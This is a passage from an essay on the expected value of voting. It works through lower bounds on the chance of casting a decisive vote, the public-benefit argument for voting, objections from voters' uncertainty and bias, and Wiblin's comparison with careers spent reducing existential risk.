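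This is a good defence of the book but not of the number, which Brennan later gave up. In *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), he accepted Barnett's argument that the random-voter model's estimates are too low. He also revised his article on voting for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Barnett quotes an earlier version, in which Brennan wrote that experts generally agree that a typical vote is worth far less than a millionth of a penny. The 2025 revision links that figure to the random-voter model and presents the forecast-based estimates and Barnett's result as alternatives.

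### A minimum that needs no detailed forecast

Replacing Brennan's coin with a bell curve raises the question of how much the estimated chance of a tie depends on that choice of curve. Ord answers it with a lower bound on the chance of a tie in any two-candidate election that the candidate with more votes wins. The bound uses only the number of other voters, n, and the underdog's chance of winning. Its one substantial assumption is that the forecast is unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak and falls away on both sides.

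Suppose 10,000 other people vote, the underdog has a 30% chance of winning, and the forecast of the leader's vote count has a single peak, above 5,000. The leader loses if she gets 0 to 4,999 votes. These 5,000 counts are all below the peak, so each is at least as likely as the one below it, and a tie at 5,000 is at least as likely as any of them.

The 5,000 losing counts share a probability of 30%, so their average probability is 0.3 divided by 5,000, or about 1 in 16,700. A tie is at least as likely as any of these counts, so its chance is at least that average. If the peak were on the underdog's side, the same reasoning would apply to the counts at which the leader wins. These share a probability of 70%, so the minimum would be higher.

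For any number of voters, the minimum is the underdog's chance divided by n/2:

chance of a tie ≥ 2 × (underdog's chance of winning) / n

If the candidates are evenly matched, the lower bound is 1/n. If the underdog has a 10% chance, it is 1/(5n), and with a 1% chance it is 1/(50n). The bound is consistent with Gelman's remark that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, because the Republican has only a tiny chance of carrying the state.

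The actual chance of casting the decisive vote is usually well above the minimum. It would equal the minimum only if the leader were as likely to get no votes as to lose by one. In the reworked version of Brennan's example, the underdog has about a 40% chance of winning, so the chance of casting the decisive vote is at least 1 in 152 million by Ord's bound. Calculated from the forecast, it is 1 in 6.3 million.

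Ord's argument also implies that someone who gives the underdog a 10% chance, and whose forecast has a single peak, must, to be consistent, give a tie a chance of at least 1/(5n). This holds whether the 10% comes from a personal hunch or a polling model, as long as the underdog's chance and the chance of a tie are the same kind of probability. Brennan's figure is consistent with the bound, but only because his model gives the underdog practically no chance.

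A similar rule covers votes that require a larger majority. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the vote, the side of the forecast without the peak may contain up to two-thirds of the possible counts instead of half. The minimum chance of casting the decisive vote is then 1.5 times the less likely outcome's chance, divided by n.

For elections in two stages, Ord applies the bound twice. Imagine a country with 100 equal constituencies of 50,000 voters each, in which the party that wins more constituencies governs. If the local underdog has a 25% chance, a voter has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the constituency. If the national underdog would have a 10% chance when that constituency is tied, the constituency has at least a 1 in 500 chance of deciding who governs. Multiplying the two gives at least 1 in 50 million, in a country of 5 million voters. The general formula is

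chance of deciding the national result ≥ 4 × u₁ × u₂ / (n₁ × n₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the local and national underdogs' chances, n₁ is the number of voters in the constituency, and n₂ is the number of constituencies. With even odds at both stages, this is again one in the total number of voters.

The version of the formula for equal constituencies does not fit the Electoral College, because states have different numbers of votes. Ord also cautions that even where the formula applies, people in safe seats may find little encouragement in it, since they are in much the same position as Utah's voters in 2008.

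### Barnett's stronger minimum

Ord's worst case spreads the underdog's chances evenly over every possible victory, including a unanimous one. Barnett, who reached his result independently, gets a higher minimum by ruling this out. He makes two assumptions about the leader's share of the other votes:

- The leader is at least as likely to get exactly half the votes as any particular smaller share. Barnett calls this partial unimodality, because it allows any number of peaks on the leader's side.
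- If the leader fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that she finishes within ten percentage points of her opponent, with between 45% and 50% of the vote.

Suppose a million other people vote and the leader has a 10% chance of failing to win a majority. By the second assumption, there is at least a 5% chance that she gets between 45% and 50%. About 50,000 counts lie in that range, and by the first assumption a tie is at least as likely as any of the others. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5% divided by 50,000, or 1 in a million. In general,

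chance of a decisive vote ≥ 10u / n

where u is the chance of an upset. This is five times Ord's minimum, because Barnett places half of the probability in a tenth of the space.

| Underdog's chance | Ord's minimum | Barnett's minimum | Barnett's minimum in Brennan's electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/n | 5/n | 1 in 24 million |
| 10% | 1/(5n) | 1/n | 1 in 122 million |
| 1% | 1/(50n) | 1/(10n) | 1 in 1.2 billion |

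To support the second assumption, Barnett looked at US Senate races in the five election years from 2010 to 2018. The leader in the polling average lost 12 of them, 11 by less than ten points. The exception was Kansas in 2014. Twelve upsets are not many, and those in the same year may share a cause, but the assumption requires only half of upsets to be that narrow. If exactly half were, and each upset was independent, the chance of finding 11 or more narrow ones among 12 would be about 1 in 315. Uncertain forecasts also meet the condition. In the 1992 presidential forecast, which had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, about 69% of the Democrats' possible popular-vote defeats were by less than ten points.

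In Brennan's example, a 1/n chance of being decisive makes a vote worth at least $134.92. Barnett's formula gives a higher minimum, because the underdog in such a close race has well over a 10% chance of winning. If that chance is 40%, the minimum is about $540. Whether this justifies going to the polls also depends on how much the result matters to each citizen, which is the other half of Barnett's argument.

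### Forecasts with two peaks

Both bounds are in trouble if the forecast has one peak on each side of 50% and a dip in between. Barnett mentions a case himself, in which two polls put a candidate at 55% and 45% and one of them is known to be fraudulent, but nobody knows which. He thinks such cases are contrived. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, argue that they are realistic. In each of their first three examples, polls put a candidate, Daisy, at 52%:

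- Some voters are hard to reach. Either the pollsters have corrected for this and Daisy will get about 52%, or they have not and she will get about 48%.
- A terrorist attack just before the election would move 4% of voters from Daisy to her more hawkish opponent. Without an attack they stay with her.
- About 4% of voters follow the instructions of a guru, who currently supports Daisy but may change his mind.

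In all three cases, 48% may be more likely than 50%, so partial unimodality fails. Liron and Enoch accept the rest of Barnett's derivation, including the assumption about narrow upsets.

Barnett answered them in correspondence, suggesting among other things that the bound could still hold in less competitive races, where the possible error is about the same size as the lead. If Daisy were at 54% and the possible shift were four points, the second peak would be at 50%, where a tie happens. Liron and Enoch reply with a case in which the shift occurs only if the race is close. Daisy's opponent belongs to a minority group whose members usually stay home, but they turn out when polls show that he might win, raising his share from 48% to 52%.

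Barnett also suggested that such effects are probably rare and small and may largely cancel out, and that voters can seldom know about them. Voters' ignorance matters because the probability here is what a voter can reasonably believe in advance. If nobody knows where the extra peaks are, averaging over all the possibilities fills in the dips. Liron and Enoch doubt that uncertainty about a forecast's shape can simply be averaged in like this, and point out that some voters know a lot about their local race. But a voter who knows of a second peak can include it in the forecast.

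Ord answers that a forecast with almost all its probability near two peaks and a negligible amount between them is very implausible before an election. A voter who expects a landslide but doesn't know for whom may still be able to split the forecast into scenarios and apply the bound to each. Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning in one scenario, and B has a 95% chance in the other. The underdog has a 5% chance in either scenario, so the chance of a tie is at least 1/(10n).

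The same method works for Liron and Enoch's cases if each scenario has a single peak. Their objection then lowers the minimum but does not remove it. The minimum now depends on the chance of an upset once it is clear whether the attack has happened or what the guru has said, rather than on Daisy's overall chance of losing, which may be close to 50%. The chance of an upset depends on how precisely the result could be forecast at that point.

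Suppose the result is a bell curve centred on 52% in one scenario and 48% in the other. Since 50% is equally far from both centres, the chance of a tie is the same whichever scenario is more likely.

| Standard deviation within each scenario | Chance of a tie | In Brennan's electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12/n | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 point | 5.4/n | 1 in 23 million |
| 0.7 points | about 1/n | about 1 in 127 million |
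| 0.5 points | 1/(37n) | 1 in 4.6 billion |

If the scenarios are equally likely and each has a standard deviation of one point, the forecast has two clear peaks and partial unimodality fails, but the chance of a tie is more than five times the baseline. The chance drops below the baseline only when the standard deviation in each scenario is less than about 0.7 points. The forecasts in the previous section were rarely that precise. Silver's forecast, made less than two weeks before the 2008 election, missed by a point or more in 28 of the 50 states.

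Liron and Enoch's evidence that two-peak forecasts occur in practice is mixed. They cite studies showing that polls in 2016 included too few white voters without college degrees, that late swings have upset other forecasts, and that endorsements can move votes. These studies show that errors can affect many voters at once. But an error that could be anything from zero to five points produces a wider forecast with one peak, not two.

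Liron and Enoch's most direct example is Silver's forecast for the 2014 US Senate elections. It gave the Republicans a better chance of holding 49 or 50 seats than 51, although 52 was the most likely number. The forecast is for seats, not for shares of the vote in any one race. It is therefore relevant to the second stage of Ord's two-stage bound, where one constituency decides the national result, but it does not show a dip at 50% among a state's voters. Liron and Enoch also cite Mulligan and Hunter's counts of real elections, in which the very smallest margins were rarer than expected. That gap was only a few votes wide, and recounts may have caused it, whereas the peaks in Liron and Enoch's examples are four percentage points apart.

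They are right that a close race does not guarantee every voter a chance of at least 1/n. A voter with good reason to expect one of two sharply separated results should use the height of the forecast at 50% instead of either bound, and may find the chance well below the baseline. But they agree with Barnett that philosophers dismissed voting to change the result far too quickly. To get back to a number like Brennan's, a forecaster would have to be able to predict the vote to within about two hundredths of a percentage point after the guru had spoken.

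## A benefit of $10 per citizen: when a vote is worth its cost

Edlin and colleagues argue that, for a voter who cares about other people, a larger electorate raises the benefit of a better result by the same factor as it lowers the chance of casting the decisive vote. The value of a vote is then about the same whether ten thousand people vote or a hundred million.

### How the size of the electorate cancels out

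They write the chance that voting, rather than staying home, changes the result as

p = K / n

where n is the number of voters and K measures how close people expect the election to be. If a forecast allows any result from a ten-point defeat to a ten-point victory, K is 5. The authors consider 10 a reasonable value for a close election, and find it hard to imagine a forecast precise enough to push K above 25.

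The benefit of the preferred candidate's victory has a personal part and a public part:

B = s + αNb

Here s is the voter's personal gain, N is the number of people the result affects, and b is the average gain per person. The voter estimates b, counting losers as well as winners. The discount α is the weight the voter gives to a stranger's gain compared with their own. Dollars are only a convenient unit for b, since much of what governments do, such as starting or avoiding a war, has no obvious price.

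When N is large, the personal part hardly matters, and multiplying the chance by the benefit gives approximately

expected value of a vote ≈ K × (N/n) × αb

N and n now appear only as a ratio, the number of people affected per voter. A country ten times as large has about ten times as many of both, so the ratio stays the same.

For a purely selfish voter, α is zero and only s is left. In the first section's example of a million voters and a forecast of 47% to 53%, K is 1/0.12, or about 8.3, and a voter with $10,000 at stake can expect to gain 8.3 cents by voting. Edlin and colleagues compare this with a voter who expects the better candidate to be worth $10 to each citizen. If a third of the population votes, there are three million citizens, and the total benefit is $30 million. A 1 in 120,000 chance of producing it is worth $250.

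| Voters | People affected | Chance that voting changes the result | Expected gain to a selfish voter with $10,000 at stake | Expected gain to the public at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1,200 | $8.33 | $250 |
| 1 million | 3 million | 1 in 120,000 | 8.3 cents | $250 |
| 100 million | 300 million | 1 in 12 million | less than a tenth of a cent | $250 |

The $250 figure depends on turnout. If only a sixth of the population votes, each voter acts for six people instead of three, and the figure doubles to $500. Edlin and colleagues think this helps keep turnout stable, because each person who stays home makes voting more worthwhile for the rest. In their model, turnout stays between about 20% and 80% even when the importance of the election varies a hundredfold.

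Because of the Electoral College, K varies widely between states. In 2008 it was about 22 in New Mexico and 0.2 in California. Gelman (2007), in *Yes, it is rational to vote*, supposes that the better candidate would be worth $50 to each of 300 million Americans, a total benefit of $15 billion (the essay mistakenly says $1.5 billion). A 1 in 10 million chance of producing it is worth $1,500. With the 2008 estimates, the value of a vote ranges from thousands of dollars to almost nothing, depending on the state.

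| Voter | Chance of deciding the presidency | Public benefit at $10 per American | Public benefit at $50 per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 1 in 6 million | $500 | $2,500 |
| National average | 1 in 60 million | $50 | $250 |
| California | 1 in 560 million | $5 | $27 |
| Utah | 1 in 5 billion | 60 cents | $3 |

Gelman therefore tells voters in Ohio and Florida that voting is rational, and those in Utah, Wyoming and Massachusetts that it may not be worth their time unless they care about a local race.

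### The discount for strangers

The $250 is the vote's value to the public as a whole. Few people value a stranger's dollar as highly as their own, and someone who values it at 10 cents (α = 0.1) should treat the $250 as $25. That person should vote if the trip costs less than $25 in time and trouble. If the trip costs $15, voting is worthwhile for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than 6 cents.

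The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that people discount much more steeply. Barnett, in *Utilitarianism and Voting* (2024), quotes his view that a typical person values their own life at least thousands of times more than a stranger's. If a voter values a stranger's benefit at a thousandth of their own, the $250 is worth 25 cents to them, and a $15 trip makes sense only if the better candidate is worth more than $600 per citizen. Barnett replies that people who are selfish most of the time can still be impartial for a while. They often support a policy because they think it good for society, and they can vote for the same reason. This seems right about political opinions, but those cost nothing to hold, and Huemer doubts that people will bear a cost of $15 to act on them. Either way, the discount affects only whether a particular person will want to make the trip, and the expected benefit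 to everyone else is still $250.

A modest concern for others has a stronger effect on how people should vote. Suppose a voter would gain $10,000 if B won but believes A would be better for three million other people by $10 each. The chance of being decisive is the same for either vote, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Voting for A is better if the voter gives strangers more than 1/3,000 of the weight they give themselves. In a company with four shareholders, by contrast, an owner may reasonably vote for their own interest. Edlin and colleagues conclude that anyone with a reason to vote in a national election has a reason to vote for the common good as they see it.

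### Barnett's condition: twice the cost

The argument is older than this model. The philosopher Derek Parfit sketched it over two pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Edlin and colleagues also acknowledge a similar model by Richard Jankowski (2002), who compared voting to buying a lottery ticket to help the poor. When Barnett took up Parfit's idea in 2020, he noted that few philosophers accepted it.

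Barnett's version needs no estimate of K. He starts with the chance that a vote makes or breaks a tie, which by his lower bound is at least 1/N in a reasonably competitive election, where N is the number of citizens. The better candidate's victory is worth b to each of them, or bN in total. Compared with staying home, a decisive vote is worth half of that. The expected benefit is therefore at least

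½ × (1/N) × bN = b/2

and voting is worthwhile if this is more than the cost c. In other words, the average benefit per citizen must be more than twice the cost of voting.

For a trip that costs $15, Barnett requires a benefit of more than $30 per citizen, whereas 60 cents is enough in the example from Edlin and colleagues. The fiftyfold difference comes from their assumptions about the election. Barnett uses a minimum chance of 1/N and allows for the possibility that every citizen votes. In the example from Edlin and colleagues, the forecast chance of a tie is almost 17 times one divided by the number of voters, and only a third of the population votes. Barnett's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a vote that fails it may still be worth casting if the race is close.

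Barnett thinks that real elections often meet the condition easily. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States an estimated $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion, or more than $4,000 per citizen. The federal government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a president who spent it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 per citizen. These figures show how much money a government handles, but the difference between two candidates is harder to measure, and the 5% is only a supposition. Barnett accepts that the condition sometimes fails, as when two candidates have similar platforms or when one would help rural voters about as much as the other would help urban ones.

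### Do people vote for this reason?

Edlin and colleagues also believe that their model describes how people behave. In the 2001 British Election Study, 66% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups that people care about, such as pensioners and the disabled. Only 25% thought it was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families. In British constituencies, third-party supporters often switch to one of the two leading candidates, which makes sense if they are thinking about what their vote might change.

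Turnout fits the model too. It is higher in national elections than in local ones, although a selfish voter should prefer local elections, where a single vote is more likely to matter. It is also higher when people expect a close race, which is hard to explain if they vote only from a sense of duty.

The paper calls this evidence "suggestive" and leaves a rigorous test to others. It acknowledges that psychological explanations could explain it just as well. Parties and the media concentrate on national and close elections, so the extra publicity could raise turnout without anyone thinking about the chance of a tie. Most of the surveys the paper cites are about which candidate people prefer, not why they vote. About a tenth of voters in the 2008 presidential election lived in California, where a vote was worth roughly a tenth of the national average. Many of them probably voted out of duty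 or habit, or because of other races on the ballot.

None of this affects the argument that public-spirited people have a reason to vote, because the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone has voted for that reason.

### Backing the worse candidate

A vote that can do a lot of good can do as much harm if it goes to the wrong candidate. In *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting*, Jason Brennan considers a swing voter in New Mexico whose vote might be worth $50,000 to the public, and points out that the voter could also do $50,000 of expected harm. He had gone further in *On the Probability of Being Decisive*, writing that if Gelman's estimates were right, most Americans almost certainly had a moral duty to abstain.

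Brennan and the philosopher Christopher Freiman developed the objection in *Why Swing State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism* (2023). Effective altruism is, roughly, the view that whatever money and time people give to others should go where it will do the most good. Its supporters check carefully whether a charity works before donating, but Brennan had complained in a blog post, *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), that many of them guess how much better one candidate is than another. He and Freiman argue that the issues are so complicated that voters can seldom have good reason to think either candidate is better.

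Doubt about which candidate is better quickly reduces the value of a vote. If a voter is 60% confident that A is better, a vote for A has a 60% chance of being worth $250 to the public and a 40% chance of costing it $250. The expected benefit is $150 minus $100, or $50. In general, if q is the probability that the voter has picked the better candidate, the expected value of the vote is 2q − 1 times what it would be if the voter were certain to be right.

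| Confidence in the preferred candidate | Expected public benefit | Value to a voter who discounts strangers to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $250 | $25 |
| 90% | $200 | $20 |
| 75% | $125 | $12.50 |
| 60% | $50 | $5 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | −$50 | −$5 |

If the trip to the polls costs $15, voting is worth it for a completely impartial voter only if they are more than 53% confident that their candidate is the better one. A voter who gives a stranger's interests a tenth of the weight of their own needs to be more than 80% confident.

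This calculation assumes that the voter's favourite would be $10 per citizen better if the voter is right and $10 worse if not, but the two amounts can differ. A voter might see a 60% chance that candidate A would be $10 per citizen worse because of economic policy, and a 40% chance that A would avoid a war and be $100 better overall. On average, A is then better by 40% of $100 minus 60% of $10, or $34 per citizen, although A is more likely than not to be the worse choice. A voter who has already averaged over the possibilities shouldn't also apply the 2q − 1 discount, because that would count the same doubt twice.

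The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar point in *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020), a reply to Brennan. A voter needs only a good reason to lean towards one candidate, and doesn't have to know how much better that candidate is. A simple rule, such as opposing an openly authoritarian candidate, may be enough. A candidate could turn out better or worse than expected in unforeseen ways, but without a reason to expect one rather than the other, these unknowns cancel out.

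A commenter on Chappell's post suggested that a good president might do harm in the long run, because American politics tends to swing back. Electing Barack Obama, for example, may have helped to bring about Donald Trump's presidency. Chappell found this more troubling than Brennan's argument and said that he would stop caring about elections if every gain provoked an equal loss. But he saw little reason to expect the reaction to be equal, because social programmes tend to survive once they exist and people quickly came to accept gay marriage.

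Chappell's reply works only for voters whose errors are as likely to favour one side as the other, and he sets aside the question of bias. Brennan's case rests largely on bias. He says most people's party loyalties come from accidents of history rather than evidence. In his 2024 essay, Barnett describes an experiment in which most people wanted higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, but when asked for a specific rate, most of them chose one below the existing rate. He also cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that the people who participate most in politics are on average the least able to explain the other side's reasons.

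Barnett answers by limiting his claim to well-informed voters. He asks whether voting is rational given the beliefs people ought to have, rather than the beliefs they have, and he concedes that reliable judges of politics may be rarer than we like to think. His conclusion is therefore compatible with Brennan's. Both writers can agree that in a close race a good judge's vote does a lot of good and a bad judge's does a lot of harm, even if they disagree about how many voters are good judges.

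### A tie as evidence

A further reason for doubt is that a vote matters only if the other voters are almost evenly divided, and their division may itself be evidence about the candidates. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, makes this argument with a model in which poorly informed voters can do better by abstaining and leaving the decision to people who know more, even if voting is free.

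An election with three voters shows how this can happen. One voter knows which candidate is better and votes accordingly. Another always votes for A. The third has no special knowledge but is 80% sure that A is better. If A is better, the other two both vote for A, and the third vote changes nothing. If B is better, they split, and the third voter decides the election. The third voter can therefore only do harm by voting for A, even though A is probably the better candidate.

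In a large election, the strength of the effect depends on how well the public can tell which candidate is better. Suppose a voter is again 80% sure that A is better, and expects A to get about 54% of the vote if that's true and 51% if B is better, with a standard deviation of two points in each case. A tie is then about six and a half times as likely if B is better, so if there is a tie, the voter's confidence in A should fall to 38%. If the two forecasts are instead 52% and 48%, a tie is equally likely whichever candidate is better, and the voter should remain 80% sure of A.

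Edlin and colleagues assume that voters don't revise their opinions in this way. They explain in a footnote that such a voter feels strongly enough about the candidates not to change their mind just because a majority disagrees. This may describe many voters accurately, but it doesn't show that their confidence is justified. They also reject Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model as an account of turnout, because it implies that large elections will be far closer than they are. This is a fair criticism of the model's predictions, but even in a realistic model a tie can be evidence about the candidates.

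The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a better defence in *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* One objection is that an even split should leave every voter only 50% confident in their choice. 80,000 Hours replies that this would follow only if the other voters were as informed, honest and motivated as oneself, but many are not. In a 2014 survey, only 38% of Americans knew that the Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, and 33% thought that the government spent more on foreign aid than on Social Security, transport or interest on its debt. Others vote from habit or self-interest, so their votes are little evidence of which candidate is best for everyone.

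The same surveys support Brennan's pessimism about the average voter, but they also give a reader who looks up the basic facts some reason to expect to do better than average. It is unclear how much better, because a voter can know who controls the House without knowing whose economic policy will work.

The article's other reply is that if everyone deferred to the even split, nobody would bother to become informed and elections would get worse. That is a good reason not to recommend deference as a general policy, but it doesn't make any individual's judgement more likely to be right.

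Most voters have seen the polls. Someone who knows the country is evenly divided, has thought about why, and is still 60% confident that their candidate is better has already accounted for most of the evidence a tie would provide. The adjustment is largest for people who are very sure of their candidate and have never asked why half the country disagrees.

### The price of an informed vote

The $15 cost of a trip to the polls leaves out the time it takes to judge the candidates well. In a passage from *Why It's OK to Ignore Politics* (2020) that Econlib reproduces, Freiman compares voting to the SAT, the American college admissions test, which takes only a few hours but requires years of preparation to answer well. Lane's *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote* (2025) applies the point to Barnett's condition, so that the benefit must be more than twice the combined cost of finding out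 which candidate is better and casting the ballot.

Whether the research is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If twenty hours of reading, at $15 an hour, increases a voter's confidence from 60% to 80%, the expected public benefit in the $10 example rises from $50 to $150. The extra $100 doesn't cover the $300 cost. With $500 per citizen at stake, the same reading adds $5,000 in expected benefit. The objection is therefore much stronger for minor elections than for important ones, and it is weaker still for people who follow politics anyway.

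Lane also argues that research can't help when experts are deeply divided on enough of the issues that matter. He thinks ordinary people should then suspend judgement, and so have no duty to vote. He makes an exception for elections in which one candidate is clearly closer to the experts on the most important questions. A defender of expected value might answer that if 55% of experts favour A's policies, a voter could be 55% confident that A is better, which still makes the vote worth $25. Lane resists counting experts this way. Expert disagreement matters less to someone with other evidence about the candidates, such as their honesty or competence.

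Even a well-informed vote takes time that could be used for something else. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, gives the example of Harriet, a heart surgeon who operates free of charge. If she spends her time studying the candidates and voting, a patient dies. Freiman assumes that her vote makes no difference, which is nearly true in Utah, but for a voter in New Mexico this assumes the point in dispute. Still, no plausible value for a single vote would make it right to let the patient die. Barnett compares voting only with staying at home. Chappell grants that voting is not always a good use of an hour, but points out that most people who skip an election don't use the hour to help anyone.

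### What the argument needs

With doubt about the candidates included, the condition for voting is

K × (N/n) × αb × (2q − 1) > c

where b is now the benefit per person if the voter has picked the better candidate. In the example with 60% confidence and no discount for strangers, the left side is 8.3 × 3 × $10 × 0.2, or $50.

The argument holds only if the total benefit grows with N. If a town votes on how to spend a fixed prize of $1 million, a larger population only divides the prize into smaller shares, and the expected value of a vote falls as the electorate grows. The chance of casting the decisive vote must also be near 1/n, as it is in competitive races but not in very safe states. Finally, the voter must be more likely than not to pick the better side or, where the possible gains and losses differ in size, have good reason to expect more benefit than harm. If the voter is more likely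 to pick the worse side, a larger population brings no extra benefit, and a closer race only increases the expected harm.

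## From campaign volunteer to a career against catastrophe: Robert Wiblin's comparison

The condition for voting compares what a person gives up with a chance multiplied by a benefit, so it can also be applied to other acts that have a small chance of helping a great many people. Robert Wiblin, who later hosted 80,000 Hours' podcast, applied this reasoning to existential risks in a 2012 blog post, *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. Existential risks, such as AI catastrophe, are risks of human extinction or of a comparably bad permanent loss. Wiblin often heard people dismiss devoting one's life to reducing them as a Pascal's mugging, because it relied on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

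Wiblin compared it with volunteering for a US presidential campaign. From the usual margins of victory and the number of active campaigners, he estimated that a volunteer's chance of swinging the result was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People might object that the candidates are too similar or that the chance is even smaller, but he had never heard anyone reject campaigning simply because it combined a low probability with a high payoff.

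He then guessed that a talented person who dedicated their life to averting a major global catastrophe would have a chance of success only ten to a hundred times lower, which puts it between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. He thought the payoff was many orders of magnitude larger than that of any election, so he concluded that the career had higher expected value, though also higher variance.

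Wiblin's range for volunteers is consistent with the forecasts. In 2008, one extra vote in New Mexico had about a 1 in 6 million chance of deciding the presidency, so a volunteer there would have needed to produce 60 extra votes to reach the top of the range and only one to exceed the bottom. At the national average of 1 in 60 million, a volunteer would have needed 600 votes to reach the top and 6 to reach the bottom.

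### Consistency and the guess

Wiblin claims that someone who accepts a 1 in 10 million chance as a reason to campaign can't reject a career against catastrophe merely because its chance of success is similarly small. He also guesses that the career's chance of success is within a factor of a hundred of the volunteer's. He doesn't argue for this guess, and asks readers who disagree to imagine that it is reasonable, to keep the post short.

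Wiblin's guess about the career's chance of success could be far too high without changing his conclusion. Suppose a volunteer has a 1 in a million chance of changing who wins, and averting a catastrophe is worth a million times as much as getting the better president. The career then has the higher expected value as long as its chance of success is above 1 in a trillion, which is at least 10,000 times lower than Wiblin's guess. But hardly anyone could tell whether the chance is 1 in a trillion or 1 in a quadrillion, and at 1 in a quadrillion, volunteering would have the higher expected value.

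The claim about consistency depends partly on what people accept, and Wiblin was mistaken about the history. Philosophers had rejected voting on exactly these grounds. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, answered two recent essays which claimed that a utilitarian should ignore very tiny chances. If they were right, a utilitarian would have no reason to vote. One can therefore consistently reject both the vote and the career, so Wiblin needs a reason to think that no chance is too small to count.

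### Nuclear engineers, pilots and asteroids

Parfit replied that a small chance matters more when more people are at risk. People may reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million risk of killing a single person, but most of us think a nuclear engineer should take the same risk seriously when a million lives are at stake.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit added that small chances build up. He imagined engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less, and whose reactors contain components that each have a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. If there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, the engineers run the risk 100,000 times a day. After ten days, there is a 63% chance that at least one component has failed catastrophically.

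Parfit concluded that no chance is too small to count if the stakes are very high or if people will run the risk very many times. His example of nuclear reactors supports the second condition much better than the first. The engineers in it are wrong to ignore component failures because disaster is almost certain in the long run, whereas a person has only one career. A reader of Wiblin's post similarly objected that expected values only make sense in aggregate, but recognized that the aggregate can come from many people who each devote their life to the cause.

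Wiblin uses this in his own argument against a cut-off. Suppose people should ignore any chance below 1 in a million, and each of 100 people has a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving some huge benefit. Individually, each should refuse to try. Together they have a chance of about 1 in 100,000, so the group should go ahead, even though the same people would be doing the same work.

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, collected real examples of small probabilities that people take seriously in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022). Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can fly and land with one engine out, and pilots practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of a failed engine, and a pilot who skipped the briefing might still handle a failure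 safely. Yet most people admire pilots who prepare carefully, and don't think they have fallen for Pascal's mugging.

Asteroids are a closer comparison, since the disaster would happen only once. Most people are glad that someone is looking for them, even though the chance of a catastrophic collision is tiny. Lewis puts the chance that a "planet killer" hits the Earth at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and lower still now that astronomers have searched for large asteroids and found none on a collision course.

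Lewis suggests one in a million as a deliberately cautious threshold, and argues that nobody should bring up Pascal's mugging for chances at or above it. He doesn't say that people should ignore all smaller chances. Doing so would rule out voting in most national elections, which is another of his examples. He also admits that the size of a chance depends on how one divides up the activity. He roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of injury. A person who ignored every chance below 1 in 100,000 would therefore never look, and crossing that way once a day for 80 years would give them about a 1 in 5 chance of injury.

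Most of these precautions require little of each person who takes them. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt or a helmet is not fanatical, but denies that one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff therefore justify arbitrary sacrifices. Looking both ways takes a second or two, while a career takes decades. Some people do spend their careers on asteroids, but Lewis allows that their efforts might do more good elsewhere. If so, he says, the reason is that the expected value of their work is too low, which a calculation would already show.

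Kokotajlo (2018) makes a similar point more cautiously in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*. It is hard to find a view that undermines the arguments for reducing existential risk but not those for wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer reactors. But every view about tiny chances of vast payoffs is controversial, and he thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

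### Proposals for a cut-off

Wiblin asked at what point between voting and existential risk we should stop trusting expected value, and could not see one. There may not need to be a single point. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theories with classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but becomes inaccurate at very high speeds. The classical formula for momentum is wrong by about one part in 20,000 at 1% of the speed of light and by more than a factor of two at 90%, but no particular speed marks the change. Expected value might likewise be a good guide at probabilities of 1 in 10 million and a bad one at 1 in 10 quadrillion, even if nobody can say exactly where it fails.

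Some philosophers do propose a cut-off. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He starts from Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it comes up heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The game's expected payout is infinite, so a player who followed expected value would give up everything to play and almost certainly end up poor.

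In the early 18th century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities. Others then proposed cut-offs. The Count of Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that sensible people don't worry about. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, slightly less than the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. He thinks the cut-off is subjective within reason, so other people may choose differently.

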